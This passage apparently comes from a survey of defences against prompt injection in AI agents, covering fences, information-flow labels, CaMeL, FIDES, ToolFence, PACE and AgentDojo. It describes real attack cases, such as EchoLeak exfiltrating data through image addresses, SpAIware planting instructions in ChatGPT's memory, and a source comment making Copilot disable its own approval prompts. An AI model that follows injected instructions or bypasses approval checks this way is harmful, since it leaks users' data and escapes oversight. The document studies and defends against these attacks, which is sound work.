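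*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) applies least privilege at each step of a task. It sorts tools into low-risk ones, which by default only read, and high-risk ones, which change something outside the agent. If the model proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets only the tools those calls use. If it proposes both, the high-risk calls must wait. A second language model then approves or rejects each high-risk call, using a short summary of the task's progress.

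The filter is ordinary software, but it cannot stop a hijacked agent that proposes only a single payment. It makes the payment tool available because the agent requested it, so only the second model can refuse the payment. The protection against that attack is therefore perceived security, however well the second model performs. A fixed rule that withheld the payment tool from every task that doesn't involve paying anyone would provide enforced security.

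A sandbox is an isolated environment that contains only the files, accounts and network connections the operator chose. Meta suggests running a research assistant's browser in a sandbox with no saved login sessions. Even if the model follows an injected instruction to open the user's bank account, it can't get past the login page. This guarantee covers only what is inside the sandbox, and it holds only if the isolation has no gaps.

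Most useful sandboxes need some network access, and data can still leak through an allowed destination. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) models EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an email made the assistant put the user's data into the address of an image. The image request went to an allowed Microsoft Teams address, which forwarded it to the attacker. Willison describes an agent that read an attacker's text in a public GitHub issue and could then publish private code in a public pull request. A network rule would not have helped, because the agent needed GitHub for its work.

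An agent can leak information even through a request that carries no data. One of Dongol's small agents is allowed to fetch only a newsletter's fixed address, with nothing attached. An injection can still make the agent attempt that fetch if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden fetch if the bit is 1. An attacker who can see whether the newsletter request happened learns the bit. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so an attacker who could repeat this for each bit would learn the code in about 20 attempts.

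### Noninterference and the meeting assistant

To prove that an agent doesn't leak, one has to define a leak. The classical definition of security is noninterference, which requires that the attacker see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the user's secrets.

Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. Suppose Alice authorises her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If the attacker asks for one, the reply depends on what her calendar contains, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it did what Alice wanted. An assistant that satisfied noninterference could never tell a stranger when Alice is free.

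The usual remedy is declassification, in which somebody writes a policy for what the agent may release. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) takes a related approach with a small programming language for agents. It proves a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and the proof was checked with the program Lean. The guarantee is probabilistic because model outputs are partly random, and it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes. Programs can reclassify data as less secret or more trustworthy, and changing one of these properties preserves the guarantee for the other. Somebody still has to decide what to reclassify for each task.

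### Relative security

Dongol avoids writing a release policy by comparing the agent with a reference agent. In his model, a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Trusted software runs the plan, and the language model does the steps that need it, such as summarising. Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through a runtime monitor. The reference agent has the same plan and monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The agent counts as relatively secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would leak.

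Each run r has secrets, attacker inputs Act(r) and attacker observations Obs(r). Two runs r₁ and r₂ form a leak if Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) but Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂), which means the attacker can tell two sets of secrets apart using the same inputs. Relative security requires that for every such leak, the reference agent also has a leak, formed by two runs r₁′ and r₂′ with the same secrets and starting memory as r₁ and r₂ respectively. The attacker's inputs in the reference runs may differ from those in the original runs.

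The meeting assistant satisfies relative security because of this last freedom. If an injected instruction makes the assistant send Alice's calendar, the attacker gains nothing, because an ordinary meeting request would have made the reference agent send it too. But if the assistant also holds a password-reset code and the injection makes it add the code to the reply, it violates relative security, because no email would have made the reference agent do that.

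Dongol proves that if the reference agent discloses at most a certain amount, so does a relatively secure agent. The operator can therefore study disclosure without considering injection.

The same freedom also makes the definition too permissive in some cases. Suppose an agent plans to tell a stranger whether a guess at a secret is correct, but an injection makes it send the whole secret. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could have told any two possible secrets apart by guessing one. Yet the injection reveals in one attempt a long code that could otherwise take millions of guesses to find.

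Dongol's second paper has an example based on real model outputs. In the online game Tensor Trust, players protect an account with a prompt that tells a model to accept only a secret access code. One 18-character input got past 43 of these defences, which used 36 different codes. Dongol placed an invented private record behind each defence and replayed the recorded answers. The input obtained all 43 records, yet the design satisfies relative security. It fails a stricter property, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the agent's actions. Dongol chose the 43 defences because the input worked on them, so they don't show how often such defences fail. Using ordinary software instead of the model to compare the code fixes the problem.

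### The fence theorem

The simplest application of relative security is to an agent that Dongol calls Leaky Summariser. Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. The plan contains no web request, but the agent can make one. The email contains an instruction to put the account number in a web address on the attacker's server and fetch that address, and the model complies. The reference agent never fetches anything, so this is a new leak.

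Fenced Summariser has the same plan, but its monitor withdraws the web tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still request the fetch, but the monitor denies it. Alice still gets her summary because the plan doesn't use the web.

The agent leaks only if it can both read the inbox and fetch web pages. With only one of these tools, it is relatively secure, as expected from the trifecta.

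The fence theorem generalises this to every plan. It says that an agent is relatively secure if the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and no trusted input ever gives those tools back. The theorem has four further conditions:

1. Each injected instruction produces one tool call and does not otherwise change the agent's memory.
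2. The model follows injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. The calls may contain any secret in memory, but their timing cannot depend on the secrets or on the monitor's earlier answers.
3. The attacker sees the content and order of the allowed calls that reach visible tools, but not their timing and not the calls that the monitor refuses. The definition compares only runs in which equally many visible calls happen between one read and the next.
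4. The run ends. For agents that may run forever, the model must not keep following injected instructions indefinitely.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. The model can follow an injected instruction only after untrusted text has entered its context. By then the monitor has withdrawn the relevant tools, so it denies the call and the plan does not advance. The reference agent waits during that step. Every other step is the same for both agents, so the attacker sees the same messages from both. This guarantee is stronger than relative security requires, and it means the guessing problem cannot arise from an injection behind a fence.

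The first condition matters because real injections can contain instructions for several steps. In another of Dongol's examples, the plan sends the attacker's email back, and the injection replaces the stored email with a secret. The plan's own call then leaks the secret, even if the other tools are fenced off. A sandbox prevents this if it discards everything the injected steps wrote to memory and the fence covers reads as well as calls. Dongol proves a version of the theorem for that case.

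Isabelle/HOL, another proof-checking program, verified the results, which take up about 31,600 lines. As with Lean, this shows that the theorems follow from the definitions, but not that a deployed agent fits those definitions. Dongol lists seven assumptions that the surrounding software must satisfy.

| Assumption | What it requires | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | The model cannot skip or change steps of the plan | A model that redirects a planned message |
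| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | A browser that the monitor does not control |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read | Software that loads a page before asking the monitor |
| Silent denials | A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see | A public error log |
| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | A reply on the user's screen that loads the attacker's image |
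| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content | A long-term memory that carries text between sessions |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources that the agent treats as trusted | A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders |

Operators could easily overlook memory and calendars because they feel like the user's own data. SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT, used a document or web page to store an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT send the user's messages to the attacker through image addresses. In Dongol's model of the attack, a fence works if it treats the memory as untrusted content, but not if it counts loading the memory as part of a clean start.

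### Late, middle and early fences

A plan can also call a lock itself, after which the monitor blocks all sending. Three of Dongol's agents differ only in when they call it.

Late Fence reads the attacker's email, then reads a secret, and then locks. The model can follow the email's instruction and send the secret before the lock takes effect. Middle Fence locks after reading the email but before reading the secret. This protects the new secret, but the agent may already have private data in memory from an earlier session, and an injected call can send that data before the lock. Early Fence locks before reading the email, and Dongol proves it secure for every choice of injected call and every schedule.

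The fence must therefore come before the untrusted text, not only before the secret. Relative security and the word "fence" come from research on processors that guess which instructions they will need and run them early. In those processors, a fence can go just before the existing instruction that would leak data. With an injection, the leaking call is new, and the model may make it at any point after reading the injected text.

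An agent that handles one request after another has to get its tools back eventually. In the Stale Loop agent, each new report from the user restores the ability to send. Yesterday's email is still in the model's context, so the model can follow the instructions in it and send today's report to the attacker. Restoring the tools only with a new session, which empties the context, prevents this.

### Approving a tool and approving a call

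Approval can let an agent use a tool after reading untrusted content. In Dongol's examples, an agent repeatedly reads an email, gets a reply that Alice has approved, and sends the reply. The agent also has private data in memory that it should never send.

Tool approval allows the agent's next message, whatever it contains. If the model follows an injected instruction after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent sends it, the private data goes to the attacker. Sending that data uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's actual reply. A limit on the number of messages fails in the same way. If the agent may send one message per run, an injected instruction can use up that message first, unless the plan has the agent send its intended message before reading any email.

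With call approval, Alice approves the exact arguments of the call, and the monitor compares them with those the model requests. The monitor blocks an injected message that contains the private data, and Alice's reply still goes out. Dongol proves that, for every injection that tries to send a message, every approved reply eventually goes out and nothing else does, provided the model does not follow injections forever.

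Timing still leaks a little information. If the private data is identical to Alice's reply, the monitor allows the injected message because it matches what she approved. The message then goes out one step early, and the monitor refuses the planned copy. The attacker receives one message with the same content either way, but someone who can measure the delay learns whether the private data equals the reply. This hardly matters for a long document, but it could matter if the private data is a yes or no and Alice often replies "yes" or "no".

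The proof treats Alice's approval as a trusted input, so it shows that the agent sends what she approved, but not that she should have approved it. If a forged email persuades her to approve a harmful reply, the monitor will let the reply through. Security therefore depends as much on how people respond to approval requests as on the monitor.

### What the fence costs

A fence around sending makes the inbox assistant safe, but it stops the assistant from replying to the mail it has just read. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and cannot reply either. A monitor that denies every call is relatively secure for the same reason. An operator who relies on the theorem therefore has to test separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

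Withdrawing a tool can even make a relatively secure agent count as insecure. Suppose the plan intentionally sends a secret to the attacker, and an injection makes the agent leak the same secret through a web request. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the operator withdraws the sending tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the web request now counts as a leak. The verdict changes because the reference agent reveals less, even though the actual agent leaks no more than before.

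Splitting permissions more finely preserves more of the agent's usefulness. In one of Dongol's examples, a mail server provides a separate sending tool for each recipient. The fence withdraws all of them except the one for the person Alice named, so the agent can still send her message after reading untrusted text. This combines least privilege with a fence, but it works only if Alice can name the recipient in advance. The theorem also assumes that injected instructions don't use the remaining tool. An injection that did use it could still send that person an unwanted message.

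These results weigh against the strong form of the claim, that untrusted content can turn any useful permission against the user. Early Fence can safely send messages before it reads any mail, and call approval allows useful replies afterwards, at least against an attacker who cannot measure timing. The results fit the weak form better, because Early Fence cannot send replies and call approval takes up Alice's time.

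### Harm without a leak

The first paper covers only leaks. By its definition, an assistant still counts as secure if an injection tricks it into sending the same calendar twice, because the second copy reveals nothing new. An assistant that makes an unauthorised payment to the attacker can count as secure for the same reason.

Dongol's second paper adds relative integrity. Given the same trusted inputs, every sequence of actions an attacker can cause must be one that the reference agent could also have carried out after reading some untrusted content. In his example, the agent's task is to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Following an instruction in the invoice to make a second payment would violate relative integrity, because the reference agent pays only once. Following an instruction to delete the email would also violate it. But following an instruction to pay Mallory instead of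 Bob is acceptable, because an ordinary invoice that named Mallory as the payee would have had the same effect.

Alice would hardly call that last outcome secure. Calling it secure makes sense only when measuring what prompt injection adds, since the plan already allowed payment to whoever the invoice named. This is the same problem as with the refund, because the reference agent cannot tell a forged invoice from a real one. Dongol proposes adding the missing check to the plan, for example by paying only Alice's known contacts.

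The fence theorem extends to relative integrity and relative robustness under similar conditions. The table shows how several defences perform in Dongol's small agents.

| Defence | Prevents new leaks | Prevents new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing injectable tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Locking after the first untrusted read | No | No |
| Allowing one message, which the plan sends before reading mail | Yes | Yes |
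| Allowing one message, still unused when the agent reads mail | No | No |
| Allowing web requests to only one address | Yes, for the two attacks tested | No |
| Approving a tool | No | No |
| Approving the exact call | Yes, if the attacker cannot measure timing | Yes |

The web-request rule shows why an operator has to state which harm a defence is meant to prevent. Fetching the newsletter leaks nothing in the two attacks that Dongol tested, but the user never asked for it, and other unrequested actions can be serious. Dongol models a 2025 vulnerability in which a comment in a source file made GitHub Copilot switch off its own approval prompts and then run a command. The reported command only opened a calculator and leaked nothing, but an attacker could have used the same route to run a destructive one.

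AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents, includes a bill with a hidden instruction to pay the attacker as well. A fence that withdraws the payment tool when the agent reads the bill blocks the attacker's payment, but it also blocks payment of the bill itself. Restricting payments to a list of Alice's usual billers blocks the attacker's payment and still lets the agent pay the bill, but an injection could still make the agent pay one of those billers twice.

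### Agents outside the proofs

The most important exclusion is agents whose model chooses every call. They have no plan fixed in advance, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. They include the inbox assistant described at the start, which decides on each step after reading the result of the last one, and any agent that has to change its approach when a tool fails. Xiang and colleagues consider such changes a normal part of general-purpose work.

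Dongol's first paper also excludes systems with several agents, side channels (indirect signals such as the size of encrypted messages), and mistakes by the planner. It excludes tools whose output depends on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs, because the query could contain private data. It gives no probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a leak that happens once in a million runs from one that happens every time.

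A fence can still be useful for an agent that chooses its own calls. If the monitor controls every route out and withdraws all of them before the first untrusted read, nothing can leave by those routes afterwards, whatever the model outputs. This guarantee follows from how the monitor works and needs no reference agent. However, the operator loses the more flexible standard that allowed the meeting assistant to send a calendar.

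*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves a result of this more basic kind. People write safety rules in formal logic, and a monitor checks each action against them. If the current state satisfies the rules and the monitor permits only actions that preserve them, the next state satisfies them too, and the same holds at each later step. The guarantee applies to any model, including one an attacker controls, but only if every action passes through the monitor. It also assumes a faithful translation of the agent's stated intentions into formal terms, which the paper acknowledges is an open research problem for ordinary language.

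## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions

Another group of designs leaves in place the tools that a fence would remove, and controls where untrusted text can go. The text may appear in the body of a message, for example, but it never reaches the part of the system that decides to send one.

The principle behind these designs is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with negative side effects on the system or its environment (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, 2025). The paper applies this to the agent's output as well as its tool calls, because a summary can contain a link with private data in its URL, and an answer corrupted by an injection can mislead another agent that reads it.

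Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They instead describe six patterns for building more limited agents that can do useful work safely. Agents built with these patterns cannot carry out arbitrary tasks, which is the kind of loss the weak form of the claim predicts.

### Six patterns and one request

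Suppose a user asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss". The calendar contains text from anyone who has sent the user an invitation, so it is untrusted.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. For example, it might plan to read today's calendar and then send an email to the boss's address, leaving only the body blank. The software refuses any call that is not on the list. An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation therefore cannot add a call or change the address, but it can still change what the body says. The boss might receive a list of invented meetings, or an insult in the user's name.

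The action-selector pattern is stricter. The model only translates a request into one of several predefined actions, and it never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might offer a link to the customer's last order or to the password settings. To send the schedule, the agent would need a predefined action that copies the calendar into an email. An invitation couldn't influence the model, but the model also couldn't shorten the schedule or leave out a private appointment.

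Map-reduce uses a separate model call, without tools, for each piece of untrusted text. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. Each call looks at one file and returns only yes or no, and another model sends the files marked yes. An attacker can still get a malicious file sent to accounts, but could have done the same with a real invoice. For the schedule, each call could return the start and end of one appointment. An attacker's invitation could then cause false times to be returned for that appointment but not for the others, and the boss would get a list of busy hours with no descriptions.

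Willison proposed the dual model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable. The privileged model can use the variable's name in a later call, and the software fills in the content when the call runs. To send the schedule, the privileged model has the quarantined model format the calendar, then uses the resulting variable as the message body. The privileged model never reads an invitation, but the boss still receives whatever the quarantined model wrote.

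In the code-then-execute design, the model writes a complete program for the task, with calls to tools and to quarantined models. The program can branch only between steps the model wrote in advance.

Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own prompt. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to talk it into a large discount. The software has the model turn the request into a database query and deletes the request before the model writes a reply from the results. The same method could remove text that a user had pasted into the request for the schedule, but it would not protect the model from text in the calendar.

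| Pattern | Fixed before the agent reads untrusted text | What an injection can still change | Tasks the pattern rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The list of possible actions | Data that an action copies without the model reading it | Anything for which the model must read a result, such as a summary |
| Plan-then-execute | The list of calls, and the arguments that the request supplies | Arguments that depend on what the agent reads, such as the body | Tasks where a result determines the next call |
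| Map-reduce | The question about each item and the form of the answer | The answer about the attacker's own item | Tasks that require reading several items together |
| Dual model | Which model has tools and which one reads untrusted text | The content of a variable, even if it is an address | Tasks where the privileged model must understand the text |
| Code-then-execute | The whole program | Values in the program, and which of its branches runs | Tasks whose steps the model cannot write in advance |
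| Context minimisation | Nothing, because the untrusted text is in the prompt | The first call, and anything the agent reads later | Replies that depend on the wording of the prompt |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three designs suitable for an email and calendar assistant: plan-then-execute, dual model and code-then-execute. All three leave the body of the message open to manipulation.

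### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, combines the dual model and code-then-execute patterns and adds a check on where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains why his own dual model pattern needed this check. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model never reads the notes, so instructions hidden in them cannot reach it. But the quarantined model has to read them to find the address, and a hidden instruction can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to that address without seeing it.

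In CaMeL, the planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. For this request, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
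```

A custom interpreter runs the program. It attaches tags to every value that record where the value came from and who may read it, and it keeps track of which values the program derived from which others. Before each tool call, it checks the tags of the arguments against a policy for that tool. (CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities, which is where the system's name comes from.)

The table shows how the request moves through the program. In this example, other people can edit the notes, and only the user and Bob have access to the document.

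| Step | What the interpreter records | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | The notes come from a file that others can edit | Nothing, because the policy always allows this call |
| Extract the name | The name comes from the notes | The quarantined model has no tools to misuse |
| Extract the address | The address comes from the notes | The answer has the form of an email address |
| Fetch the document | The document comes from the drive, and the notes determined which one; the user and Bob may read it | Nothing, because the policy always allows this call |
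| Send the email | – | The user's policy counts the recipient as trusted, and the recipient may read the document |

Normally the address is Bob's, and the interpreter sends the document. If an attacker has put a false address in the notes, the program stays the same and the address has the right form, but the last check fails. The interpreter can then refuse the call or ask the user.

The policy determines which other attacks get through. Suppose the injection keeps Bob's address but replaces the document's name with the name of a salary list. A policy that checks only whether the recipient is trusted would let the list go to Bob, but one that also checks who may read the document would block it unless Bob already had access.

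The design also has a privacy benefit. The planning model never receives tool results, so a user could plan with a large commercial model and process private text with a smaller one on their own machine.

The CaMeL paper does not claim to have solved prompt injection. It says, in a passage Willison quotes, that users have to specify and maintain the policies, and that balancing security with user fatigue is difficult. CaMeL enforces its policy whatever the models output, but when it asks the user about an unknown address, the protection depends on the user's answer.

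### FIDES and information-flow labels

CaMeL's planning model must finish the program before any results come in. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the planning model chooses its calls one at a time and labels restrict what it may do next.

Each label has two parts. One is integrity, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other is the set of people allowed to read the data. If the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and only people who could read both may read it. For instance, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read a report, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read an email, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. In symbols, with i for integrity and R for the set of readers:

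(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂), where i = T only if i₁ = i₂ = T

FIDES applies the same rule to language models. It cannot determine which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so it gives the output the combined label of everything in the context.

Before each tool call, a runtime monitor checks the labels. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** The call goes ahead only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The operator can require some arguments to be trusted, such as the recipient, and accept others that are not, such as the body.
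- **Permitted flow.** Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Permitted flow alone does not stop an injection from making the agent send a message, but it limits which data each recipient can receive. Trusted action alone lets users share private data on purpose. For example, a user might ask the agent to send their schedule to their boss, who may not have access to their calendar. The monitor allows the call if no untrusted text was in the context when the agent decided to make it.

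Labels alone would make an email assistant almost useless. After it reads one message from a stranger, its context is untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks every later call that matters. FIDES therefore hides data in variables, as in the dual model pattern, but only if the data would change the context's label. For example, the planning model might see when an email arrived, but only variable names in place of its subject and body. For the schedule, the planning model gets a variable for the calendar text, has a quarantined model format the text, and passes the result on as the email body, so the context stays trusted throughout.

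The planning model can also read a variable's contents. The context then takes on the variable's label, and the monitor blocks any later call that needs a trusted context. This works like a fence, except that the planning model decides when to trigger it.

FIDES can also let the planning model read a restricted answer about a text without reading the text itself. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model queries a quarantined model about whether there is such a request, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no. The planning model reads the answer. If it is yes, a second query stores the meeting details in a variable, which the planning model uses to create the event. The answer adds only one bit of untrusted data to the context. FIDES includes the data type in the label, so a policy can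 allow an untrusted yes or no and still reject untrusted free text. An attacker can therefore cause a bogus event, but can't make the agent forward the mailbox.

However, the labels do not record the number of these bits. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so a planning model that has opened forty yes-or-no answers has the same label as one that has opened only one. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested left out restricted answers because most of the test tasks didn't need them.

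Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers private data that the agent copies into a call but not what an attacker can infer from which calls the agent makes. If an agent books a meeting room only when a private email mentions a merger, anyone who can see the bookings may learn about the merger. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking almost every publicly visible call after the agent has read anything private.

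### Prudentia and the number of questions

When a call fails a policy check, the software can ask the user to approve it instead of ending the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, try to reduce how often this happens. They point out that the planning models in CaMeL and FIDES are not given the policies, which leads to avoidable refusals.

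Prudentia is an agent built on FIDES. Its tool descriptions include each tool's policy, and the planning model tracks its context's label. When the model considers opening a variable, it is supposed to explain why this is necessary and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. These changes are all in the model's instructions and tools. The monitor is the same as in FIDES, so if the planning model ignores the instructions, the agent becomes less useful but not less secure.

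Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted text, rather than approve each call that follows from it. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a consequential call. If the agent opens the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email instead, the software relabels it as trusted, and the agent does all ten items without asking again. If no consequential calls will follow, Prudentia can skip the question and let the context become untrusted. In tests on AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

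Endorsement saves time, but it makes more depend on a single answer. If the seventh item is an attacker's request for a payment, a user who approves calls one at a time will see the payment by itself, while a user who endorses the email has to notice the request in the list, and the monitor will not intervene afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues rejected a similar shortcut for secrecy, in which the user would clear a private document for release in general, because whether private information should be shared depends on the situation.

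The monitor decides when to ask for the user's approval, so an attacker cannot make the agent skip the request. But the attacker may be able to influence what the user sees in it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to future work, but suggest that it show the data's labels and origin, since attackers cannot change the labels.

### What has to be right

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all trust the user, the planning model and the tools. Their guarantees also depend on correct labels and policies, which are easy to get wrong.

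FIDES depends on someone labelling which data is untrusted. In their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This measures the mechanism cleanly, but the operator of a real mailbox has no such list of attacks. If the operator wrongly labels the calendar as trusted, FIDES will show outsiders' invitations to the planning model and still treat the context as trusted.

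Writing policies is also hard. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out the access rules in Amazon's cloud service. He is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about such rules, and hopes for well-chosen defaults.

A plan can be wrong even without an attack. One test task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines because they were untrusted, but left the amounts and dates visible. The planning model decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the subject lines. This was the right outcome for the test, and it broke no policy because the decision used only trusted data. With different transactions, the same reasoning could have led the model to change the password unnecessarily.

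The user's request can also contain an attack, because people paste text from websites into their prompts and these systems treat the whole request as trusted. An injection in the pasted text reaches the planning model directly and can influence the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that only context minimisation addresses such attacks, and that it stops only some of them.

Even if all these conditions hold, the text the quarantined model returns may be false. If a hostile review makes that model recommend a bad hotel, the agent can present the recommendation without making any forbidden call, and a user who books the hotel has still acted on an attacker's advice. AgentDojo counts some attacks of this kind as successes, but Costa and colleagues exclude them because they only change text. The exclusion is consistent with what FIDES is meant to guarantee.

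### When an email has to decide the next step

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use their travel-refund example to criticize designs like these, which would ignore a genuine approval along with a forged one. FIDES could instead have a quarantined model check whether the email contains an approval and give the planning model only the yes or no. That would keep injected instructions away from the planning model, but a yes would be enough for a forged approval to succeed. Limiting how much information gets through helps against text that tries to take over the planning model, but not against an attacker who lies about what the agent asked.

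The operator can instead get better evidence for that bit. A policy that accepts approvals only from the department head's authenticated account would reject a colleague's email that truthfully quotes the approval, and would accept a false approval from anyone who had taken over the account. If the agent can look up the approval in the expenses system, the operator can label the result as trusted. The email then only prompts the lookup, and the agent can pay the refund without breaking the trusted-action policy. If there is no such record, the agent can ask the user, who may not know.

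Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest a layered design, in which a model judges whether an action is appropriate and a separate layer checks claims against reliable sources. But some tasks give the second layer nothing to check, because the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the text it reads. Costa and colleagues found that in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks, the right sequence of tool calls depended on what the agent read. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payments by design, because it cannot distinguish the instructions the user meant from any that an attacker added.

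Software repair is another difficult case. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) argues that plan-first designs such as CaMeL suit it badly, because a programmer has to inspect the code, run it, see what fails and revise the diagnosis many times. In the paper's design, an Explore Agent reads the untrusted bug report but cannot run anything, and a separate Safe Agent runs commands without ever seeing the report. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews the Safe Agent's work so far and can send it a short hint about what to do next.

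The hints are free text, so they can convey much more than a yes or no, and the Safe Agent can change course at any point. But the hints can also carry an attack. Hu and colleagues limit their length and run each one through an injection detector, explicitly assuming that the strongest current models are hard to inject with a short text. The system enforces the length limit, but that no short hint can mislead the Safe Agent is a prediction about how a model will behave. Twin Agent can do more kinds of work than CaMeL, but its guarantee is weaker.

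### Permissions for particular arguments

Other work from 2026 lets the agent read untrusted text in the ordinary loop and checks the details of each tool call the agent proposes. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) starts from attacks that use the expected tool but change an argument. In its example, the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, but a message from another source tells the agent to use a different account. A list of permitted tools would not catch this, because the tool and the amount are correct.

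Before the agent starts, a separate model, given only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, writes a set of narrow permissions. Each permission specifies whether a sensitive argument must match the request exactly or appear in a particular field of a particular tool's output, and how many times the agent can use the permission. A monitor that contains no language model then checks every call. In the example, the amount must be $100 and the account must come from the bill, so the monitor refuses the payment to the other account. The limit on uses also prevents a second payment to a genuine biller, which a list of approved billers would allow.

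The guarantee differs from that of CaMeL or FIDES. Untrusted text can influence which calls the agent proposes, but it can supply a sensitive value only if the permission names its source. If the permission names a bill as the source and an attacker wrote that bill, the payment still goes to the attacker.

ToolFence is more flexible than a fixed plan because it can add permissions during the task. A user might ask the agent to reply to an email with a file from a cloud drive, and the initial permissions might not include the search needed to find it. The agent can propose the search, and ToolFence passes the proposal to an isolated model, which can approve a new permission. An agent following injected instructions can make such proposals too, so in these cases the security depends on the isolated model's judgement and is apparent rather than guaranteed. ToolFence can also reuse the form of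 an approved permission with new values in later sessions, which saves time but could repeat a mistake.

*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) drops the assumption that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Its example is a third-party "skill" (a package of code and written instructions) for sending email. The code always sends whatever body the model gives it. The instructions in a safe version tell the model to fill in a fixed template, while those in a malicious version tell it to include a password. A reviewer who examined only the code would see no difference. The paper proves that if a review produces the same evidence for a safe version and a leaking one, a sound review process cannot exempt either from later checks. The reasoning, similar to that behind Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, is that identical evidence leads to identical decisions.

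PACE runs two checks on each tool call immediately before it executes, when the actual arguments are known. One compares the call's effects with permissions that the software derives from the user's request alone, so nothing the model writes can extend them. The other looks for a recorded path from untrusted text or private data to a harmful effect and breaks any path it finds, usually by blocking the call.

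Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for a strict version of PACE, in which the final form of every call must pass both checks. All their experiments used a more lenient version, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the user's request authorises the effects, and can apply certain predefined repairs to a call without checking the result again. A restored call is still within the user's authority, but the proof that no recorded path connects untrusted text to its effects no longer applies. The lenient version exists because the path check can make the agent much less useful. In one set of AgentDojo cases, that check alone reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. Even the strict version covers only effects listed in the operator's description of each tool, and its search for private data in the arguments can detect encoded copies but not paraphrases or translations.

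## Benchmark experiments on what defences cost

The drop in completed tasks under PACE's path check is hard to interpret without knowing what the tasks were and how the testers scored them. Most published figures of this kind come from one test set, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *AgentDojo*.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

AgentDojo simulates four environments: an office suite (mail, calendar and files), a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same environment. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs, including the bill with a hidden instruction mentioned earlier. The original version has 97 tasks and 27 goals in total, which make 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 pairs across the four environments.

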